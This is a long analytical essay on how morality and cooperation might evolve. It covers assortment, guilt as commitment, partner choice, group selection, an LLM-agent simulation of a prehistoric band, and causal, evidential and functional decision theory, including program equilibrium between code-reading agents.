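The first part is what she will actually get. The second is what she would get if the other person did the same as she does. The number κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is purely selfish, and at 1 she asks only what would happen if both of them acted alike. In the prisoner's dilemma, she values her options as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
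|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3κ |
| Defect | 5 − 4κ | 1 |
| She cooperates if | κ is above 1/2 | κ is above 1/3 |

One half and one third were also the thresholds for assortment. Alger and Weibull proved that when people cannot see each other's preferences, selection favours a degree of morality equal to the degree of assortment. Suppose that everyone does *y* and a rare mutant does *x*. With assortment *r*, the mutant meets another mutant with probability *r*, so it averages (1 − *r*) π(*x*, *y*) + *r* π(*x*, *x*). People whose κ equals *r* are already maximising exactly this quantity, so no mutant can do better by acting differently. (Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what a similar person will do makes much the same calculation, but selection can produce the preference without any such reasoning.)

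The idea extends to large groups. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), a shopper whose degree of morality is 0.3 judges a polluting product as if every other shopper had a 30% chance of copying her choice. She knows that her own purchase barely affects the air, but she gives some weight to what would happen if many people bought the same product.

The theorem shows that a preference for more than one's own gain can be the best one for fitness. It gives less support to kindness towards strangers because, as *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out, the evolved degree of morality is zero if people meet at random. The formula also fits some behaviour badly. In experiments, most people cooperate if they expect the other person to cooperate and defect if they expect defection. With the payoffs in the table, someone whose κ is between 1/3 and 1/2 does the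 reverse, and no fixed κ produces the common pattern.

### Guilt as a guarantee

The economist Robert Frank proposed another explanation in *Passions within Reason* (1988). A guilty conscience makes people give up chances to cheat, but if others can tell that they have one, they will trust them with opportunities that a cheat never gets. Frank regarded such feelings as a form of commitment, because they limit what a person will do and so make future cooperation believable.

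Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate the argument with a trust game. Anna has 3 euros and can keep them or give them to Ben. If she gives them to him, they become 6 euros, and he decides how much to return. If Ben is selfish, he would return nothing, so Anna keeps her money and he gets nothing. If Ben would feel too guilty to return less than 4 euros, and Anna knows this, she gives him the money. She ends up with 4 euros and he ends up with 2. Ben's guilt leaves him better off than if he were selfish, even though it makes him return money he could have kept.

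They use a similar game to explain friendship. Each of two friends is either lucky and has 3, or unlucky and has 0. If only one is lucky, sharing leaves them with 2 each. The lucky one always does better by not sharing. But if each has an independent one-in-two chance of being lucky, friends who are sure to share average 1.75, compared with 1.5 for those who never do. Sincere affection can provide this assurance. It also helps explain why people say "you would have done the same for me" to friends who never had the chance to help and may never have it. Ordinary reciprocity doesn't explain this remark well.

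Frank's argument works only if people can recognise trustworthy partners. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put students who were strangers into groups of three and let them talk for up to half an hour. Each student then privately played a one-round prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. Students defected in about 26% of their choices. Their predictions were right 57% of the time when they expected defection and 81% of the time when they expected cooperation. Some groups had been allowed to make promises, so the students may have relied partly on what people said rather than on signs of what they felt.

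Strangers can therefore predict who will cooperate better than chance, but perhaps not well enough for natural selection to favour cooperating with those they trust. The percentages imply that students trusted 89% of those who went on to cooperate and about 60% of those who went on to defect. If nearly everybody in a population cooperated with people they judged trustworthy and defected against the rest, with these error rates, they would average about 2.9 with the standard payoffs, while a rare defector would average about 3.4. Defectors would do worse only if people trusted fewer than 47% of them. Half an hour of conversation isn't enough for that, but people in small groups knew each other for years, heard about each other from others, and could refuse to play.

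Another problem is that people may evolve to imitate the signs of a conscience without having one. If nearly everyone is sincere, few people check, and mimics do well. As mimics become common, checking becomes worthwhile and sincere people regain their advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect this cycle to continue indefinitely, because neither a fully honest population nor a fully dishonest one is stable. Frank thought feelings such as embarrassment are hard to fake because we have little control over blushing and facial expressions. But his theory still predicts that some people will lack a conscience and hide it well, and some people do seem to fit that description.

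The same argument explains less attractive feelings, such as anger. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many people refuse low offers, which leaves them worse off than accepting. But someone known to have a temper will get better offers. People refuse less often when a computer made the offer, or when the proposer's only alternative was even less equal. This suggests that they are responding to how they have been treated as well as to the size of their share. A gangster who destroys the shops of people who won't pay him also benefits from a reputation for anger. So commitment can make people vengeful and good at extortion as well as reliable friends.

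### Choosing partners for the hunt

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that a sense of fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. Suppose two equally skilled hunters kill an animal worth 10. If one regularly keeps 7 and leaves 3, somebody else can offer her partner 4 and still keep 6, which gives him a reason to leave. Offers can keep improving until each hunter gets 5, because neither would then gain by finding another equally good partner. A hunter who contributes more can expect a better offer elsewhere, so shares should roughly follow contributions.

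A hunter could calculate each time whether being fair would benefit him, but people would avoid him if they noticed that he was fair only when it did. Baumard and his colleagues concluded that the safest way to have a good reputation was to care about fairness for its own sake. In their view, this also explains why people consider what each person deserves, not just how to help as much as possible. Other researchers have since applied this reasoning to people's choice of AI systems.

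The argument depends on both partners having good alternatives. A widow with small children and few people to turn to might accept 2 out of 10, and no rival would have to offer her much more. Most people would call that exploitation, but bargaining alone would make it normal. Partner choice can also reward people for putting up with bad treatment because, as Akdeniz and van Veelen note, someone proposing a split would rather deal with a person who accepts low offers. When the two are already stuck with each other, by contrast, a person with a temper gets better offers.

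In Scientific American's *The Origins of Human Morality*, Michael Tomasello, the psychologist who tested toddlers' helpfulness, traces morality to a time when people could not get enough food alone. Chimpanzees sometimes surround a monkey together, but each tries to catch it for itself, and the others get meat mainly because the captor can't keep them away. Tomasello thinks that by about 400,000 years ago some early humans, probably *Homo heidelbergensis*, got most of their food by working together. They could choose their partners, so anyone who was bad at working together, or who took all the meat, would have found no partners and gone hungry.

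This is known as the interdependence hypothesis. If I can't hunt without you, I have a reason to keep you healthy even if you never repay a particular favour. The biologist Gilbert Roberts expressed this in a form similar to Hamilton's rule. Selection favours help when

stake × benefit > cost,

where the stake measures how much the helper's own fitness depends on the recipient's. If an injured partner gains 0.5 offspring from a few days' food and the helper recovers half of that gain through better hunting, the help is worth up to 0.25 offspring to the helper. A full sibling would be worth the same through shared genes alone.

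Tomasello traces fairness and guilt to working together. When two people hunt antelope, one has to chase and the other has to throw the spear. Both learn what the person in each role ought to do, whoever it is. Since they could swap roles, they come to regard each other as equally deserving. They also agree, at least implicitly, that a person who lets the other down deserves blame. When one fails, he judges himself by this shared standard, and Tomasello thinks guilt is this self-judgement. It differs from a fear of gossip because the guilty person agrees with the criticism.

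Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2011 Katharina Hamann and colleagues found that three-year-olds shared rewards more equally after working together for them than after finding them by luck, while working together made no such difference to chimpanzees. But children today grow up among people who already have norms of fairness, so their behaviour is indirect evidence of what early humans felt. Archaeologists can infer from bones and tools that early people hunted large animals and shared the meat, but not whether they felt guilty about taking too much.

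### Competition between groups

In Tomasello's account, a second step came with modern humans, more than 200,000 years ago. Populations grew, groups competed, and people needed to recognise strangers from their own group. They judged by how a stranger spoke, prepared food and behaved. Following the group's customs became a way to show loyalty, and some customs became moral rules that seemed to hold for everyone.

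*A commitment account of norm externalisation* offers a reason why people treat their moral rules as more than personal preferences. In a larger society, people have to choose partners they know less well. Someone who believes cheating is wrong for everybody advertises that she won't cheat, and she protects herself from exploitation by demanding the same of others.

Some theorists give groups a larger role. Cooperators can lose to defectors inside every group and still increase overall if groups with many cooperators grow faster. For example, if the members of two equal-sized groups play the prisoner's dilemma among themselves, and one group has 90% cooperators and the other 10%, the first group can grow fast enough to raise cooperators' share of the combined population above its starting 50%, even as their share falls within each group.

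| | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|
| Group with 90% cooperators | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Group with 10% cooperators | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Most cooperators live in the prosperous group, so cooperators do better on average even though defectors do better within each group. Critics of group selection say that this is just assortment, which inclusive fitness already covers, and assortment is indeed 0.64 in this example. Supporters reply that calculating by group describes the process more clearly. Much of that dispute is about how to do the calculation. The factual dispute is about whether human groups stayed different enough for long enough for cooperation to spread. Defectors gain ground in both groups in the example, and people who marry into other groups make the groups more alike.

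Culture might keep groups different even when migration mixes their genes, because newcomers can adopt local customs and people may punish them if they don't. In 2009 Adrian Bell and colleagues estimated that differences between neighbouring societies accounted for about 8% of cultural variation but only about 0.5% of genetic variation. If groups with helpful customs expand or attract imitators, those customs can spread, and genes for learning and obeying rules may spread with them. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that this could matter but doubt that it explains everything people do in the name of fairness. When experimenters made the chips in an ultimatum game worth more to one player than to the other, people tended to favour whichever idea of fairness suited them, rather than the division that would have produced the largest combined payoff.

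### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry proposed that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. His theory, morality-as-cooperation, predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting others' property. Bravery and deference are on the list because they can settle a contest without a damaging fight, if the weaker side gives way.

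In 2019 Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from around the world. They searched for passages about the seven behaviours and noted whether people considered each one good or bad. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he feared nobody. In that case, two of the seven behaviours, bravery and respect for property, conflicted.

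This is strong evidence that people widely value cooperation, but much weaker evidence that morality consists of nothing else. The team looked for cooperative behaviour, so it could not have discovered how many moral rules are about something different, such as food taboos or sexual purity. Records can also be incomplete, and not every society's records mentioned all seven behaviours. The result also doesn't show whether the approval comes from genes or culture, since every society that lasts has to solve similar problems.

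### A simulated band of hunters

Most of these models leave out memory, conversation and misunderstanding. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to include them by having language models play the members of a prehistoric band. Each simulated person, or agent, had health points and could gather plants, hunt, send messages, give away health, rob, fight or reproduce. An agent died when it ran out of health or reached the age of 20 steps. Reproducing took 10 health points from the parent, and a child began with 3, so it usually needed feeding. According to the prompt, a hunt was likely to succeed in one round only if about four agents took part.

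The researchers gave each agent one of four moral types in its instructions, and children inherited their parent's type without mutation. Selfish agents cared about their own survival and number of offspring but did not look after the young. Kin-focused agents cared only about relatives, and reciprocal agents cared about others who would care for them in return. Universal agents cared about everyone, including those who had harmed them, and never robbed or fought. Each run started with two agents of each type and lasted at most 80 steps. The table gives the number of runs in which each type had living members at the end. More than one type could survive the same run.

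| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Families did best when food was plentiful, because dying parents could pass their remaining health to their children. When food was scarce or communication was limited, kin-focused agents never survived to the end of a run. Universal agents survived every run in which agents could not see each other's types. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the universal agents' unconditional help made misunderstandings unlikely, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperator for a cheat and refused to work with it.

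The results for universal and reciprocal agents are too close to support firm conclusions. According to the paper's discussion, universal agents did better when communication was limited, but the table shows that reciprocal agents survived one more run. With only four runs in that setting, either result could easily be chance. The evidence that kin-focused agents fail in harsher settings is clearer. They survived six of eight runs with plentiful food, but none of the eight runs in the two harsher settings.

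The team also checked whether agents behaved as instructed by having another language model guess each agent's type from its actions. It was right about 89% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 78% when the agents ran without memory, 82% without planning, 84% without a final round of reflection, and 67% without any of the three. These tests show that memory helped agents act in character, but not which parts of the mind helped morality evolve. Two other language models produced similar results in the first setting, with kin-focused agents surviving most often.

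The selfish agents' poor record partly reflects how the researchers defined them. An agent that leaves a child with 3 health points to fend for itself will have trouble founding a lineage even if it treats its hunting partners well. The instructions also gave every agent a form for recording each hunt, with spaces for judging whether the agent that made the kill had shared the meat fairly and for planning retaliation if it hadn't. So the agents didn't have to invent the idea of punishing cheats.

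A deeper limit is that the language models were trained on human text, including many stories in which people reward loyalty, shun thieves and seek revenge. An agent that distrusts a selfish neighbour may therefore be repeating what humans have written about such neighbours. The simulation can suggest how moral types might fare once people have human ideas about morality, but it can't show that those ideas would arise in creatures that lacked them.

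### Who gets left out

In one run with scarce food, a reciprocal agent noticed two selfish agents at the first step and proposed that the others join together to kill them. Both selfish agents were dead by step 15, leaving no offspring. The second died after a coordinated attack by the reciprocal agent and a kin-focused one. The killers were protecting a cooperative group, and the instructions for reciprocal agents described such agents as fair, caring and trustworthy towards their allies.

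The mechanisms that favour fairness, guilt and loyalty usually favour them only towards some people. Repeated play does not favour fairness towards a traveller who will leave tomorrow, nor does partner choice favour fairness towards someone nobody needs as a partner. These mechanisms would leave people indifferent to such individuals, whereas competition between groups can produce active hostility, because a group may gain by taking another's land or food.

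In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated groups whose members could inherit a tendency to make sacrifices for their group, a tendency to be hostile to outsiders, or both. People who made sacrifices but were not hostile lost out to selfish members of their own group, while hostile people who would not make sacrifices missed the benefits of peaceful trade and seldom fought for the group. But the two tendencies could spread together, because having many members with both helped a group win wars. Nobody knows how common war was among early humans, so this may not be what happened. If it is, some of the feelings that lead people to sacrifice themselves for their group evolved because they also made people willing to kill outsiders.

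## Can reasoning about decisions produce cooperation?

Selection can make cooperators common without any of them knowing why cooperation benefits them. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that agents could also reason their way to cooperation, even if they are selfish, interact only once and choose in secret. If so, a thoughtful enough agent might arrive at something like human fairness without human ancestors.

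The usual view is that agents who play a prisoner's dilemma only once should defect. Suppose Maya and Tom play one in separate rooms. Maya follows causal decision theory, so she judges each option by what it would cause. Her choice can't affect Tom's, and defecting gets her more whatever he does, so she defects, however likely she thinks he is to cooperate. Tom reasons the same way, and they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

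### Superrational players

According to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Maya has overlooked that Tom is reasoning just as she is. In a 1983 magazine column, he argued that if the problem has one right answer, equally good reasoners with the same information will all find it. So either both players will cooperate or both will defect, and since 3 is better than 1, the right answer must be to cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and count on others to do the same.

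He tried the game on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 dollars. If all had cooperated, each would have earned $57, and if all had defected, $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Two friends picked at random would have only a 56% chance of having made the same choice.

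This is consistent with Hofstadter's claim, which was only that superrational players would cooperate with each other, but it suggests that a superrational player will seldom know that she is facing another one.

### One's own choice as evidence

Evidential decision theory covers cases in which the players match only some of the time. An agent who follows it chooses the act that she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. Maya can use the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which weights each payoff by the probability of Tom's move given her own. If he matches her with probability *m*, whichever move she makes, then

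cooperating is worth 3*m*, and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*.

Cooperating is better if 3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, which means that *m* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance that Tom matches her | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Philosophers have argued about this reasoning mostly through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. You can take both a clear box holding $1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Evidential theorists therefore take only the closed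 box. Causal theorists take both, because leaving the $1,000 behind can't change what is already in the closed box.

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma can be two Newcomb problems side by side. Suppose each player can either cooperate, which gives the other player a million, or defect, which gives herself a thousand. Each player can then be sure of a thousand by defecting, but whether she gets the million depends on the other player, whose choice tends to match hers.

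When asked why they aren't rich, causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards people for being irrational, so it's no surprise that irrational people do well. They also have a case in which evidential reasoning looks foolish. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential reasoner who would enjoy smoking gives it up because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. But giving it up doesn't change whether she has the lesion, so it does nothing for her health. Causal theorists think Maya would make the same mistake by cooperating with Tom, because her choice would be evidence that he will cooperate without making him any more likely to do so.

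### Is the twin argument a fallacy?

The game theorist Ken Binmore called Hofstadter's kind of reasoning the fallacy of the twins. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he accepted that two rational players in the same position will do the same thing, but only because each does what is best for her. To find out what is best, a player has to compare all the possible outcomes, including the one where she defects and the other cooperates. The twin argument rules out that outcome from the start, on the grounds that rational players always match. But if one player acted irrationally, nothing would make the other do the same.

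Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains more exactly what the two sides disagree about. On the standard definition, a choice is rational if it is the best one given what the player wants and believes. Suppose a player believes that the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Cooperating is then rational for her, so critics have to say that the belief is unreasonable. Bonanno notes that the belief is logically coherent but breaks a rule that many game theorists add, that a player who imagines changing her own move must not change her beliefs about the other player's move. They justify this rule by pointing out that neither choice can influence the other.

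Binmore's objection seems much weaker for exact copies than for two people who merely resemble each other. If two computers run the same program on the same input, without any randomness, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so it is reasonable to leave that combination out.

How similar people are also matters to evidential theorists, because most real choices probably match too rarely to reach the 5/7 needed for cooperation. If half of all players cooperate and everyone chooses independently, two players make the same choice half the time. For two strangers to match 5/7 of the time, their choices would need a correlation of 3/7, or about 0.43.

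Even that may not be enough, because Maya also has to learn something new about Tom from her choice. She probably feels tempted to defect before she decides. If that temptation is what she and Tom have in common, she has already learned what she can about him, and resisting it gives her no further reason to think that he will resist. Some evidential theorists use this point to explain why their theory permits smoking in the lesion case, but it also weakens their reason to cooperate. Experimenters have found that real twins cooperate more than strangers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing suggests that they do so because of the twin argument.

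### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that a rational person should first choose what sort of person to be. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she takes to be constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else. If people could always tell which type others were, constrained maximisers would each get a payoff of 3 when they met, and straightforward maximisers would never get more than 1.

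People aren't so easy to read, and Gauthier worked out how readable they need to be. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for her own kind and loses out. All other meetings end in mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, the averages are

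constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*.

Constrained maximisers do better if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

In a population made up almost entirely of constrained maximisers, two of them must recognise each other at least twice as often as they are fooled by an impostor. If constrained maximisers make up half the population, the ratio has to exceed 2.5, and if they make up a tenth, 6.5. The students in Frank's experiment trusted 89% of cooperators but also about 60% of defectors. Two cooperators would therefore trust each other about 79% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.3, well below the minimum of 2.

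Binmore thought Gauthier had simply assumed that people can't hide their dispositions. Someone who looks like a constrained maximiser but defects would do best.

Many philosophers also doubt that an act becomes rational because it comes from a useful disposition. If Maya has already won Tom's trust, defecting still earns her 5 instead of 3. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. His critics reply that a person can benefit from becoming someone who acts irrationally.

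### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this dispute its best-known example. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but is very good at spotting lies. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is right 99% of the time, and the traveller counts her own death as a loss of $1,000,000.

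Once in the city, a traveller who reasons causally sees nothing to gain by paying. One who reasons evidentially agrees, because she already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news. Both can foresee in the desert that they won't pay, so neither can honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves them there.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory to deal with such cases. An agent who follows it thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever anyone computes that function. The driver can predict the traveller only by working out, in some form, what the traveller's own reasoning will conclude. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two of them to calculators on opposite sides of the world that both add 6,288 and 1,048. The calculators have no effect on each other, but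 if both work they will show the same answer. When the traveller asks what would happen if her reasoning ended in "don't pay", she therefore imagines a driver who foresaw this. Her expected results are

if she pays: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

if she doesn't: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000.

So she pays. With these stakes, paying is the better policy if the driver predicts her choice correctly more than about 50.03% of the time.

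This reasoning also leads the agent to cooperate with an exact twin. But the agent smokes in the lesion case, because a lesion involves no prediction of anyone's decision.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma with an exact twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one | Take one |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
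| Hitchhiker in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal reasoner would bind herself in advance to pay if she could, so by her own standards she should stop reasoning causally. Some causal theorists accept this. They say it can be rational to want to bind yourself beforehand and also rational to keep the money afterwards, because the situation has changed. The dispute seems hard to settle because defenders of paying compare whole lives, including those in which the traveller dies in the desert, while their opponents compare only what the traveller can still affect.

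The theory also lacks a good method for reasoning about what would happen if a function gave a different output. A function's output is logically necessary, so an agent who imagines a different one is imagining something impossible, like a world where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. The philosopher William MacAskill has raised the related objection that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems compute the same function. Two copies of a program clearly do, but it is unclear what would count as the same function in Maya's brain and Tom's.

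A human driver has only an impression of the traveller, not a model of her brain. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests that trying to model another person's decisions is much like judging her by her reputation. This makes the theory seem less exotic but also less necessary, because a causal reasoner with a reputation to protect will pay the driver too, unless she is sure that nobody would hear of her failure to pay.

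### Programs that read each other's code

Two computer programs can inspect each other far more thoroughly than two people can. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before moving. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium. Even causal reasoners have a reason to cooperate here, because the program a player submits affects what the other program does.

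One extra space in the text is enough to make the programs defect. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues described a more flexible program, FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots with different code will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, both would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so they cooperate.

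Caspar Oesterheld replaced the proof with simulation in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other in a chain that stops after about twenty steps on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average against it.

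These results show that players can cooperate in a single game without affection, shared history or threat of punishment if they are transparent enough. We can't learn much about people from them, because people can't publish the code behind their decisions and wouldn't recognize it.

### Selection does the same sum

In 1994 the philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed that natural selection can carry out the evidential calculation without anyone reasoning at all. Suppose that players inherit their moves. The average payoff of a type is the sum, over all the types it might meet, of

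(the chance of meeting that type, given one's own type) × (the payoff against it).

If pairs form at random, an individual's type doesn't affect its chance of meeting a cooperator, and the calculation is the same as the one causal reasoners use in the prisoner's dilemma. If individuals tend to meet their own type, the calculation is the same as the one evidential reasoners use. Suppose that each type meets its own kind with probability *m*. Cooperators then average 3*m* and defectors 5 − 4*m*, so cooperators have more offspring if *m* is above 5/7, just as Maya should cooperate if Tom matches her more than 5/7 of the time.

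The objections to evidential reasoning don't apply here, because nobody has to believe that her choice affects her partner's or is evidence that he will cooperate. But some mechanism must still pair people of the same type, and the calculation doesn't include one. When half the population cooperates, *m* reaches 5/7 only if assortment reaches 3/7, which is lower than between full siblings but far higher than between strangers.

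Selection can also favour keeping a promise that an evidential reasoner would break. Imagine 1,000 travellers who would pay the driver after reaching the city and 1,000 who wouldn't. The driver rescues about 990 of the payers and 10 of the others. Once in the city, an evidential reasoner no longer considers the desert and wouldn't pay, because paying brings no further benefit. But selection acts on all 2,000 travellers, including those who died, so nearly all the survivors are people who pay.

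### Are gratitude and honour substitutes for reasoning?

The forum essay *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* builds a theory of morality on this comparison. Natural selection is the driver and the evolved mind is the hitchhiker, because a mind gets the chance to "decide to pay" only if earlier minds of its type did. If this is right, honour and gratitude do for people what functional decision theory would do for a perfect reasoner. Frank similarly argues that emotions serve as commitments.

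The essay compares two explanations of why a survivor pays the driver who rescued him. Either he values her welfare, or he values only his own but decides in a way that gets people like him rescued. His payment looks the same in both cases, but for humans the first explanation seems better. Grateful people usually want their rescuer to do well and will help her in ways they never promised. A causal reasoner who hates breaking his word also pays, without any unusual decision theory. Natural selection could more easily have produced a painful feeling than an ability to reason about mathematical functions.

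A further test of the idea is whether the feelings appear only where the reasoning calls for them. Suppose a man promises a friend that he will look after her garden when she dies, and she leaves him her savings. If nobody else knew of the promise, reciprocity and gossip give him little reason to keep it. Functional reasoning gives him one if she would have seen through a false promise and left the money elsewhere. In that case the feeling and the reasoning agree. But if he knows that she would have left him the money anyway, functional reasoning gives him no reason to tend the garden, yet most people would still feel bound to do it.

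Honour therefore applies more widely than what it is supposed to replace. We would expect this of a rough substitute, but also if honour evolved through repeated dealings and people then applied it to everything they promise. We can't use Skyrms's calculation to decide between these histories, because it works for any source of correlation, whether kinship, reputation or a readable face. The essay also uses the hitchhiker comparison to explain parental care, but Hamilton's rule already explains that without it.

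### What people do when they don't know

If people had some instinct for evidential reasoning, that instinct should show when they don't know the other player's move. For *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had Princeton students play a series of one-round games on a computer, each with a different unseen opponent. In the prisoner's dilemmas, players earned 75 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the other player 25. Sometimes the students learned their opponent's move before choosing their own.

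| What the student knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other had defected | 3% |
| The other had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

This is odd, because the opponent must have either cooperated or defected, and someone who would defect in both cases has no reason to cooperate when she doesn't know which it was. Yet in about a quarter of the sets of three choices, a student defected both when she knew the opponent had defected and when she knew the opponent had cooperated, but cooperated when she didn't know.

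An evidential reasoner would do that, because Maya's choice is evidence about Tom's move only while she doesn't know it. Shafir and Tversky also gave students a version of Newcomb's problem, and about two thirds took only one box. But the researchers suggested another explanation, that people often fail to think through each possibility separately and may act *as if* they could influence the other player without really believing it. A student may think about what would be best for both players until she knows the other's move, and then about what she can still gain. Supporting this, the economist Rachel Croson later found that people defected more often if she first asked them to guess what the other player would do.

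The pattern also depends on the setting. Only 16% of these students repaid cooperation, but in 1999 Nahoko Hayashi and colleagues found that most players in Japan and the United States cooperated after learning that their partner had. Those players seem to have cared about fairness, a motive that neither causal nor evidential reasoning provides. Shafir and Tversky's results show that many people don't reason as causal theorists think they should, but they are weak evidence that people cooperate because of the twin argument, and no evidence that natural selection made that argument intuitive.

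### Could any intelligent agent derive morality?

In *Morality as Cooperation Part II* (2024), the software engineer DeLesley Hutchins builds on the theory that Curry and his colleagues tested. He goes further by trying to derive moral rules through steps that any rational agent could follow, whatever it wants. He assumes a group of selfish agents with different goals who can talk, bargain, and help or harm each other, and who gain over time by cooperating.

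Each agent begins by judging particular acts by how they affect it. Killing a competitor may be good for it, while killing a trading partner may be bad. It then forms general rules about kinds of act, such as that killing disrupts cooperation. Finally, it asks what would happen if everyone could do the same in similar situations. If the result would hinder agents in pursuing their goals, the act is wrong. Hutchins takes this last step from Kant and expects it to yield liberty, property, honesty, bans on harm, and punishment of free riders.

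He illustrates this with cases that a simple count of lives can't separate. A firefighter who can reach only one room saves five people instead of one. A doctor kills a healthy patient and uses her organs to save five others. Each saves four lives on balance, but if doctors could do this, nobody would dare to see one. The explanation is good, but it depends heavily on how we describe the act. If doctors killed patients only when nobody would ever find out, people would have no reason to stay away, yet most of us would still consider it murder.

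The weak point is the step from "it would be bad if everyone did this" to "I shouldn't do it". When one agent steals, the others don't all start stealing. This is Binmore's objection again, and the twin argument could answer it only if the agents' choices were closely linked. Hutchins relies instead on repeated dealings and enforcement. He says a code without punishment would not be stable, and treats moral codes as contracts that agents accept because they gain more than they lose. That makes his argument more plausible, but it now depends mostly on the mechanisms of the cooperation account, and Kant's test mainly helps the agents find rules they can all accept.

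They may also leave others out of the agreement. The rule "nobody may harm an agent that can retaliate" would suit every agent able to retaliate, and they could all adopt it. Hutchins would presumably object that it isn't universal, but agents who care only about their own goals have no reason to want a wider rule unless the weak have something to offer. In one of his examples, an agent that wants paperclips buys steel from an agent that wants profit, while a third, which wants to preserve other species, "looks on helplessly from the sidelines". The species themselves have no part in the negotiation. Hutchins doesn't claim to have solved these problems, and *Morality as Cooperation Part III* concedes that the evolution of morality has had failure modes, with the Second World War as an example. (He hopes that AI systems could reach a moral code in this way, which depends partly on what humans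 would have to offer them.)

### Choices that don't respond to one's own

Suppose Tom would cooperate with probability *a* if Maya cooperated and with probability *b* if she defected. She has a reason to cooperate only if

3*a* > 1 + 4*b*.

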